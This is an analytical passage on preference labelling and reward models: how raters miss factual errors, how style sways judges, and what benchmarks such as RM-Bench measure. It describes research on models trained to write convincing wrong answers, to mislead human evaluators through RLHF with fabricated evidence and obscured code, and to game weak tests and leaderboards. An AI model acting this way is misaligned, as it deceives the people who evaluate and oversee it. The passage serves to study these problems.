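The crowdworkers did no better when asked only about accuracy. They rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955, which is practically a tie. A separate question about accuracy can therefore help judges who recognise an error but would otherwise give too much weight to the prose, though it helps much less if they haven't noticed anything wrong.

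### Search, time and skipping

None of the four studies compared similar raters with and without web search. Sharma et al. banned it, while Hosking et al. and Kabir et al. allowed it, but their questions and raters differed too much for the results to show what search contributed. The HelpSteer3 guidelines let raters use search engines and public sources but ban tools such as ChatGPT. Wang et al. did not report how many errors raters caught by looking things up.

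Search only helps if the rater has a reason to look something up. B states "September 1665" confidently, so a rater may not think to check it. A guideline could require raters to look up every date, name and number that matters to the question, instead of just allowing them to search. This would take longer, but an auditor could check whether raters had done it.

The effect of giving raters more time is also unmeasured. Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on each pair, and Kabir and colleagues' programmers spent about four minutes on each question, but neither study compared different time limits. A study could measure the effect by giving similar raters the same pairs with different time limits and counting the errors they miss.

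Letting raters skip a pair helps only when they know they can't judge it. Kabir and colleagues' participants could skip questions but still missed 39% of the incorrect answers. Raters may also differ in how readily they skip. Mikhailov and colleagues translated the same 20 requests into six languages and began with 200 pairs of answers in each. The Spanish raters rejected 114 pairs and the French raters 97, while those working in Urdu, Hindi and Yoruba rejected none.

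Raters judged the two answers equally truthful in 85 of the 86 remaining Spanish pairs, but in only 28% of the Yoruba pairs. Models may well make more mistakes in Yoruba, and the review process was different, so skipping can't explain the whole gap. But if raters skip the pairs that are hardest to check, the remaining data may contain few pairs in which one answer is more accurate. The developer would avoid some wrong labels but have less data for teaching a reward model about accuracy.

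### Critiques written by a model

A language model could also point out possible errors before the rater chooses. Sharma and colleagues recommended giving raters more help but did not test this.

An LLM critic can make the same mistakes as an LLM judge. GPT-4 preferred fluent falsehoods to accurate but ungrammatical answers, and Wu and Aji found that it sometimes preferred a longer answer even after detecting its factual errors. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also turn a rater against a correct answer. A critic that identifies a claim and a source without recommending a winner would probably be safer. For B, it could point to the year and link to London Museum's page on the fire, so the rater could check the date without trusting the critic. A trial would need to count both the errors that raters caught with the critic's help and the correct answers that they rejected.

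## How much is clear writing worth?

Clear writing can make an answer easier to check. Suppose a math solution contains the mistake "12 × 8 = 98". A reader can easily spot it on a line of its own, but may miss it in the middle of a paragraph that solves the problem three different ways, and then trust the final number.

Even a reader who cares only about truth benefits from clear working, because it exposes mistakes. That is a good reason to count clarity as part of an answer's value, as the overall-usefulness rule does. But supporters of the correctness-first rule can point out that presentation often sways readers without helping them, as when a confident tone hides errors or headings make a thin answer look thorough.

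### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

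The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The contractors judged the model's early solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as its training went on. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to check its work.

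To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, using a Bradley-Terry loss to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trained in two roles, set by its prompt. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.
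3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and started the next round.

In the version that worked best, a helpful solution earned a positive reward only if it was correct and more convincing than the average for that problem. A correct solution that the verifier rated unconvincing got −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. An accurate but muddled answer like A would do badly under this reward.

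The researchers also tried a reward closer to the correctness-first rule. Every wrong solution got the same low reward, and convincingness mattered only among the correct ones. This reward worked less well. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky solutions had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. They may also have tuned this version poorly, and the result is weak evidence about how human raters should choose between two answers.

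### The legibility tax

Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model, and far more of them were correct. But the prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

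The mistakes in the sneaky solutions grew subtler, and the contractors judged those solutions less accurately, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A model that learns to write convincingly can therefore use that skill to make wrong answers convincing. The researchers also attacked the verifier by rewarding a prover only for being convincing, and they counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, these attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round.

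Some of the accuracy that models lose when trained to write easily checked solutions may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model can check them. This resembles having an editor turn an accurate but unclear answer into an accurate and clear one.

The verifier's size also mattered. When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. Something similar could happen with human raters, since experts who can follow a terse answer have little reason to rate it lower, even if the intended reader could not follow it. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this. Their results come from short maths problems with known answers and from people working under time limits, so they may overstate how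 much clarity helps a patient reader.

### Comparing proofs that are already correct

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) studied how equally accurate answers differ. They had 13 leading language models and two weaker ones write full solutions to 382 competition problems, and compared two models on a problem only when both solved it correctly. Three of their five measures concern individual proofs, and the other two concern a model's range.

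| Quality | What it measures | Agreement between human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | How little text one could cut without changing the argument | 58.2% |
| Computational ease | How far the proof avoids long calculations and case-checking | 84.8% |
| Cognitive simplicity | How easy the argument is to follow | 80.7% |
| Diversity | How many different approaches the model takes over four attempts | Not tested |
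| Adaptivity | Whether the model can use a technique that the user asks for | Not tested |

The agreement figures come from 62 pairs of proofs, each judged by two people. When one person had a preference and the other had none, that counted as half an agreement. The sample is small, and three of the four annotators helped write the study. Still, the annotators largely agreed on which argument was easier to follow, so clarity is not purely a matter of taste, at least for readers with similar training.

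Conciseness was harder to judge because the proofs were wordy in different ways, and annotators noticed different parts. They considered the shorter proof more concise only 42.3% of the time, since a proof can be long because the argument needs the space.

The three most accurate models received the top rating on four of the five qualities. Across all the models, though, accuracy correlated only weakly with every quality except adaptivity, which requires a correct proof by definition. The other rank correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60.7% of the problems, but its solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would not measure this burden on readers.

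Petrov and colleagues then repeated the comparison with incorrect proofs included. On the study's rating scale, a 400-point lead means a 73% chance of winning a comparison.

| Model | Problems solved | Computational ease, correct proofs only | Computational ease, all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1609 | 1233 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 34.3% | 1151 | 1477 |

Step 3.5 Flash went from well behind to first among all the models because many of its wrong proofs made simple, high-level arguments that didn't work. A proof is easier to keep simple when it doesn't have to be correct. This strongly supports checking correctness before giving credit for clarity. The same reasoning applies to answer B, whose writer could be fluent without looking up the year.

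Asking models to write proofs that were easier to follow also lowered the share of problems they solved by a median of 1.8 percentage points. Strongly instructing them to be brief lowered it by 10.9 points, because they left out steps that the proofs needed. Guidelines that reward short answers as clearer could encourage the same omissions.

### Removing style from a leaderboard

The case against rewarding presentation uses evidence from votes as well as proofs. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They have no annotation guidelines, so they judge each answer as a whole, by whatever criteria they like. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the leaderboard, describes an attempt to separate a model's style from the substance of its answers.

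The leaderboard already used the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into a score for each model. Style control adds the differences in presentation between the two answers to the same formula:

$$P(M \text{ beats } N) = \sigma(\beta_M - \beta_N + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here $\beta_M$ and $\beta_N$ are the strengths of the two models. The four $z$ terms are the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning votes. The regression estimates the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ values together, and the leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

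The length term is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their weights comparable. Length had a weight of 0.249, and the other three features had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If two equally strong models used the same formatting, an answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56% of votes. If the answers instead differed only by one rescaled unit of lists, the one with more lists would win about 51%.

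Several models changed rank substantially in 2024, both overall and on a set of harder prompts.

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had apparently ranked higher partly because their answers were long and heavily formatted. The top model kept its place, so style did not fully explain the rankings.

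### What the adjustment can't tell apart

Suppose M beats N in 60% of votes because M includes a useful worked step that N leaves out, and the step makes M's answers one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.41 in the formula. If length has a weight of 0.25, the adjustment reduces M's lead to 0.16, or a 54% win rate. The adjustment would be the same if the extra length were padding.

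LMSYS acknowledges this problem, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning that makes an answer both longer and better. Longer answers win more often, but we can't tell from the votes how much of this is due to length itself. An experiment could measure this better by showing voters the same content with and without padding or headings. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials.

Even a perfect estimate would leave a value judgment to make. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which makes a similar correction to an automatic benchmark, treats length as an "undesirable mediator", a way for a model to win votes that ought not to count. That is reasonable when the extra length is padding, but when it is a worked step the reader needed, the correction removes credit for part of what made the answer good.

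Style control also doesn't check facts. If B and C had the same length and formatting, the regression would count every vote B won for its fluent prose as evidence of the model's strength, even though B gives the wrong year. The adjusted score is closer to a measure of popularity at equal length and formatting than to a measure of accuracy.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published after the leaderboard was renamed LMArena, also added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. With this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The operators again warned that a positive tone might accompany better answers.

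That version of Llama 4 Maverick had already caused a dispute. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *From Lists to Emojis* found that models can climb such rankings by exploiting a preference for lists, links, bold text and emoji. A regression can correct only for the features it includes, so a developer who trains for votes may exploit others instead.

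One fixed set of style variables doesn't suit every task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operators went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking as the default for models that search the web, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 they added corrections to several leaderboards for a new source of votes, including one for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and loading time on a rival leaderboard. Few people would object to correcting for an answer's position on the screen, since it has nothing to do with quality. Correcting for length is harder to justify, because the extra text is sometimes information the reader wanted.

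### Accuracy and fluency in translation

Translation researchers had a similar disagreement. Some argued that a translator must give up fluency to capture every detail of the original, while others found that accurate translations also tended to be fluent. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) argues that both can be right. The first three rows below are the paper's example, with scores that start at 25 and lose points for marked errors. The other three rows are invented scores for a harder sentence.

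| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| "I issued you a refund of the book", using the German for "gave" | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| The same, using "issued" in an everyday tense | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| The same, using "issued" in a formal written tense | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Harder sentence, version 1 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Harder sentence, version 2 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Harder sentence, version 3 | 15.0 | 13.0 |

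Across all six translations, accuracy and fluency have a correlation of 0.95, because translations of the easy sentence score well on both and translations of the hard one score badly on both. But among the three translations of the refund sentence, the correlation is −0.85. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

In a large set of machine translations, human ratings of accuracy and fluency had an overall correlation of 0.39, but for most sentences the correlation among translations of the same sentence was negative. In a set of translations by learners, most sentences also showed a trade-off, but the overall correlation was close to zero (−0.09), perhaps because so many translations got full marks.

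Lim and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula for the probability of a translation $y$ given a source text $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The first factor on the right stands for accuracy, since it is high when a reader could recover the source from the translation. The second stands for fluency, since it is high when the text is natural in the target language. The best candidate translations have roughly the same product, so one that scores higher than another on one factor must score lower on the other.

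Similarly, better chat models tend to be both more accurate and more fluent, so a rater may treat good prose as a sign of good facts. That shortcut can work for comparing many models but fail for comparing two answers to the same question. A conflict pair also doesn't prove that accuracy and clarity conflict, because both answers may be poor. C is as accurate as A and easy to read, so a readable sentence about the Great Fire can still give the right year. The trade-off becomes real among good answers, for example when a summary for a seven-year-old has to leave out a detail.

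### Which tasks and readers need it most

The best version of the refund sentence also depends on its use. If accuracy has less than about 19% of the weight and fluency has the rest, the version with "gave" scores highest. Between about 19% and 71%, the everyday version with "issued" scores highest, and above that the formal one does. Lim and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more in legal texts, while fluency may take priority in informal conversation.

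The correctness-first rule is easier to defend for short factual questions, since even A's clumsy sentence gives the user the one fact they want. The rule also suits raters who see only the finished text and can't tell whether it is simple because the writer understood the subject or because the writer skipped the hard part, as with the failed proofs.

Clarity deserves more weight when the reader has to follow the answer, check it or act on it. A student who can't follow a correct proof learns little from it. A programmer reviewing code needs it to be clear enough to find the bugs, and a patient needs to understand painkiller instructions to take the drug safely.

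How much clarity is worth also depends on what the reader knows. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may prefer a compressed proof and fill in the missing steps, while a novice needs them written out. Someone converting the proof into a form that a computer can check may want every detail, however tedious. A guideline that tells raters to prefer the clearer answer should therefore say who the reader is, because raters will otherwise judge by what is clear to them.

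## What reward models learn from these judgements

A label doesn't show whether the rater missed an error or forgave it, so both have the same effect on training. The damage from a missed error depends partly on the guideline's rule for choosing between answers that seem equally accurate.

### What a missed error teaches

The following calculation is an illustration with made-up detection rates. Many raters compare A, the accurate but clumsy answer about the Great Fire, with B, the fluent one that gives the wrong year, under the correctness-first rule. Each notices the error with probability $d$, and nobody sees an error where there is none. As before, those who notice it choose A and the others choose B for its writing, so A wins a share $d$ of the labels. The average loss for a reward gap $g$ in A's favour is

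$$L(g) = -d\log\sigma(g) - (1-d)\log\sigma(-g)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(g) = d$, which gives

$$g = \ln\frac{d}{1-d}$$

If 90% of raters notice the error in the fluent answer, the reward model scores the accurate answer 2.20 higher. If 40% notice it, the model scores the fluent answer 0.41 higher, even though every rater followed a rule that puts accuracy first.

A guideline could instead tell raters who see no difference in accuracy to choose at random, or to record a tie that the developer leaves out of training.

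| Raters who notice the error | Gap if the others choose by writing | Gap if the others choose at random | Labels lost if the others record a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.39 | 40% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.85 | 60% |

The effect of a missed error on the reward model depends on the tie-breaking rule. If raters who miss the error choose at random, A also gets half of their labels, so the gap stays positive. If they record a tie, every remaining label for the pair is right, but a share $1-d$ of the labels is missing.

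Dropping ties would also leave the labels with no evidence that C, the clear and correct sentence, is better than A. Raters would have to record a tie between them, as they would for any two answers that seemed equally accurate. The developer would have to collect that evidence separately, from pairs whose accuracy somebody had already checked.

Filtering for agreement doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three raters judge each pair by the original rule and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. The gap triples in whichever direction most raters already leaned, to 1.22 when 60% of raters notice the error and to −1.22 when 40% do. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used roughly this kind of filter for HelpSteer3-Preference. They dropped a pair if the three scores they kept were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3, and they left out of training any pair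 whose average rounded to zero. These rules would remove many pairs on which raters split over an error but keep a pair on which everyone missed it.

A reward model can learn to reward accuracy and still show a negative gap. Suppose it adds one amount to an answer's score for accuracy and another for good writing, and that raters choose the better written of two equally accurate answers 90% of the time. Good writing then adds 2.20. If only 40% of raters notice the error in conflict pairs, accuracy adds 1.79, because the amount for accuracy minus the amount for good writing must be −0.41. The reward model would score a true answer above a false one written equally well, but would still rank B above A. To detect this, a test has to vary the facts and the presentation independently.

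### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind with 1,327 prompts. For each of 129 chat prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) to make it insert factual errors. People checked both versions. For 529 maths problems and 228 programming tasks, the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer from several GPT-4o attempts at each. The other 441 prompts test safety, where the correct response is to help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones.

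Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings, lists and other formatting. The formatted version is GPT-4o's normal answer. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make the plain version, and summarised the plain version to make the concise one. For the chat prompts, correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the formatted style.

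Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons for each prompt.

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The easy, normal and hard scores are the percentages of those comparisons in which the reward model rates the correct answer higher. A reward model that judged only style and always favoured the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard. One that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

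Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These four show how differently they responded to style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the best average score. It chose correctly about three times in four when the styles matched, but less than half the time when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. On these hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in programming. It had learned something about accuracy but often rewarded style more. The scores don't show whether missed errors in its training labels were the cause.

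SOLAR did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so it seems to have favoured shorter answers. A developer who corrects too strongly for length could produce a model with the same bias.

One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66, a much larger change than the 0.01 difference between the correct and incorrect terms.

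RM-Bench's hard score compares concise correct answers with long, formatted incorrect ones. The correct answers are short but not clumsy, so the score doesn't quite test accurate but unclear answers against fluent but wrong ones. It measures how far polish can outweigh accuracy, and provides little evidence about clarity. A preference for length also lowers the normal score, which uses matched comparisons, because the formatted incorrect answers in the chat set average 489 tokens, 66 more than the correct ones.

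### Results since 2024

Reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, roughly 10 points above the best earlier results they knew of. JudgeBench has 620 difficult pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. GPT-4o wrote the answers for 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 270.

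*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of models on both tests. The table combines some of its results with the HelpSteer3 results.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 74.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Best HelpSteer3 reward models | 82.4 | 73.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 73.4 |

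The row for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, NVIDIA's earlier model, gives some idea of what changed between the company's two projects. The annotation guidelines changed little, since NVIDIA built the HelpSteer3 guidelines on the previous ones. But the new dataset was more than four times as large, and it added programming, science and other languages, with specialist raters for each. The starting language model was also newer. Better data, labelled under much the same rule, may explain most of the improvement, but nobody has measured the effect of each change separately.

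Yue and colleagues later found a higher score with an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which averaged 79.5% on RM-Bench by itself and 87.8% with its written instructions for each subject area. They held back some of the prompts to develop the instructions, so the results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

A judge can have a high average despite a low hard score, but the average limits how low that score can be. A judge that got every easy and normal comparison right would still need a hard score of at least 63% to average 87.8%, or at least 47% to average 82.4%. The true hard scores are probably higher, because few models are perfect on the easy and normal comparisons.

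Ordinary factual errors are still hard for judges to detect. With its instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly in 95.6% of the maths comparisons but only 79.6% of the chat ones, where the incorrect answers contain planted factual errors. SOLAR had already reached 78.6% on the chat set in 2024. A judge can redo a calculation using only the text in front of it, but it has to know the correct year to recognise a wrong one.

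### Training pairs with planted errors

Developers don't need raters to find errors if they plant the errors themselves. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built some of their training pairs this way in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. ChatGPT first answered a question using passages from a web search. A language model then broke the answer into separate claims, replaced them with false but believable ones, and combined these into a fluent answer. The researchers paired this corrupted answer with either the original or an answer ChatGPT had written without the search results, and labelled the corrupted one as worse.

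For the London question, the method might change C to "The Great Fire of London burned from 2 to 6 September 1665." The label is right even if no rater would have spotted the change, so the detection rate no longer matters. The two sentences are equally well written, so only the year can explain the result.

Rosset and colleagues used this method, among others, to make pairs. They trained a small preference model on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then trained new versions with more kinds of pair, each for the same number of steps. The ranking score below would be 100 if the model always put the best answer first.

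| Training pairs | Ranking score on Stack Exchange | Accuracy on WebGPT comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 31.2 | 51.1% |
| Plus answers to related questions, as losers | 64.3 | 55.7% |
| Plus answers with and without search results | 65.5 | 57.6% |
| Plus corrupted facts | 65.3 | 55.4% |

Adding the corrupted facts slightly lowered the results on these two tests and on the four others in the study. The tests measured agreement with upvotes, relevance labels and human preferences, so a model could get better at detecting falsehoods without scoring higher, particularly if the voters had missed errors themselves. The corrupted pairs also took training steps away from the other kinds of pairs. The ranking tests included answers to related questions as distractors, which makes the large jump in the second row less impressive.

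Planted errors have two weaknesses as training data. First, a language model that inserts errors may leave stylistic traces, and a reward model could learn to recognise those instead of checking facts. Kirchner and colleagues suspected something similar when their verifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by style. Second, a reward model can't learn how much bad writing a correct date should outweigh from a pair that differs only in the year. To teach it that, the developer would have to pair a clumsy true answer with a fluent corrupted one and label the pair using the correctness-first rule.

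### How the policy magnifies a small gap

The policy can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the usual formulation of the training problem, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If 40% of raters notice the wrong year, the gap of −0.41 multiplies the odds of B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Of the two answers, the policy then writes B 98% of the time. If 60% of raters notice, it writes A 98% of the time. Training in practice needn't reach this optimum, but a modest change in detection can reverse what the policy learns.

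Liu and colleagues tested whether reward model scores were related to policy performance in four pairs of reward models and policies. Policies whose reward models had higher hard scores on chat had smaller drops in performance when an automatic evaluation corrected for length and formatting. Across maths, programming and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and 0.51), so the evidence is only suggestive.

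### When training makes errors harder to find

So far we have treated the detection rate as a fixed property of the raters, but a policy that earns reward by convincing people may also produce errors that they find harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

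The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards, one that imitated earlier human judgements of such arguments and one based on votes on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups had to say whether the output was correct, and they earned more when they were right. The students could run the programs. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it did change how the evaluators judged them.

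| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Incorrect outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators caught 59% of the incorrect answers before training and 35% afterwards. If raters caught errors in conflict pairs at those rates, the gap in the earlier formula would go from 0.36 in favour of the accurate answer to 0.62 in favour of the wrong one. Collecting fresh labels on the trained model's output would then make the problem worse. This is only a rough estimate, because these evaluators judged one output at a time rather than comparing pairs.

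The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, and some incorrect programs passed them all. The unclear code made errors harder to catch, which is another reason to treat clarity as an aid to accuracy. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors they missed.

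As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their incorrect outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that many of the findings may be due largely to major bugs, which made the training set-up unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. In one of the reading experiments, for example, the reward model received the question and the two possible answers but not the passage. It could hardly learn which answer was correct, so a persuasive argument was one of the few things left to reward. The critics corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence there for the original claims. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates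 an incentive to mislead people. They published a reply from the original researchers alongside their critique.

The critique doesn't change the finding that people in the study accepted more incorrect outputs from the trained models, but it greatly weakens the case that normal preference training would have the same effect. The programming result was already limited evidence for this, because its reward came from two tests per problem, not from a reward model trained on human labels. The safest conclusion is that a policy can learn to exploit a reward that barely depends on the truth. It is still unknown how often carefully collected preference labels produce such a reward.

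### Separating style from substance

One way to stop presentation from raising the reward is to have the reward model score different qualities separately, as some raters do. Liu and colleagues tested this with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Correct answers clearly got higher correctness scores regardless of length only on the safety prompts, where one answer refused and the other didn't. In maths and programming, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so changing the weight given to each score would not have helped much.

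Written instructions for an LLM judge have worked better. Yue and colleagues' instructions raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's RM-Bench average by 8.3 points and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by 5.5, from 71.9% to 77.3%. Using them on the wrong kind of question had side effects. These are the approximate results for Qwen3-8B, two of them on parts of RewardBench 2.

| Test | No instructions | Instructions developed for factual questions | Instructions developed for staying on topic |
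|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 52% | 64% | 41% |
| Staying on topic | 74% | 69% | 81% |
| RM-Bench chat | 67% | 74% | 63% |

Instructions for factual questions helped the judge on both tests where the winner depends on factual accuracy, but made it worse at recognising answers that stayed on topic. Instructions for staying on topic did the reverse. Any guideline with a single order of priority has this problem, whether a person or a model applies it.

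Letting the judge reason before it chooses can also help, though more in maths than on factual questions. On RewardBench 2, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 85% in maths, but only from 52% to 58% on factual questions. Reasoning can help a model catch a mistake in a calculation, but it can't make up for a fact the model never learned.

Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University developed a diffusion reward model that preserves disagreement between raters by producing a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In the repeated ratings they examined from HelpSteer2, where raters scored correctness from 0 to 4, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart for 42% of answers, and 24% of answers had both low and high scores. An error that most raters missed could cause this pattern, because the few who noticed it would mark the answer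 down while the rest gave it full marks, and a single reward would average the two groups together.

The diffusion model's rewards split into separate clusters for 38% of answers whose correctness raters roughly agreed on, and for 62% of answers that received both low and high correctness scores. Developers could treat such a split as a warning to check the answer. When the researchers discarded the least certain 30% of the model's decisions, those cases were left undecided, but accuracy on five sets of questions with checkable answers rose by an average of 2.8 points, and by 6.2 in maths.

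The model did less well at separating quality from style. It scored 68.8% on RM-Bench, about one point above ArmoRM, a conventional reward model trained on the same data. It reuses the language model from FsfairX, an older reward model that scored 71.7%. Recording disagreement may help a developer find doubtful answers, but it doesn't by itself stop length and formatting from raising the reward.

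### Changing only the guideline

No published study seems to have had raters judge the same conflict pairs under two orders of priority and then trained a reward model on each set of labels. Yue and colleagues varied the instructions but didn't train a model on the resulting choices. Rosset and colleagues trained a separate model for each set of principles, but those principles determined which pairs went into the data, not how a rater judged a given pair.

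Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with their policies. All four started from the same language model and trained on 60,000 examples, but their labels came from different sources.

| Source of the labels | How the winner was chosen | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's raters | Which answer is more helpful and honest | 60.1 |
| Stack Exchange | Users' votes | 56.9 |
| Nectar | GPT-4's rankings | 54.1 |
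| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' votes, with no guideline | 52.2 |

Models trained with DPO on the same four datasets ranked in the same order. The instruction about honesty may not explain the result in the first row, because the questions, the answers and the people differed as well. Anthropic's data also included conversations about harmful requests, and a third of the prompts in RM-Bench test safety.

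An experiment that changed only the guideline would need to measure how many errors the raters noticed. Suppose, as before, that half the raters who notice the error forgive it under the overall-usefulness rule.

| Raters who notice the error | Gap under correctness-first | Gap under overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | −0.20 |
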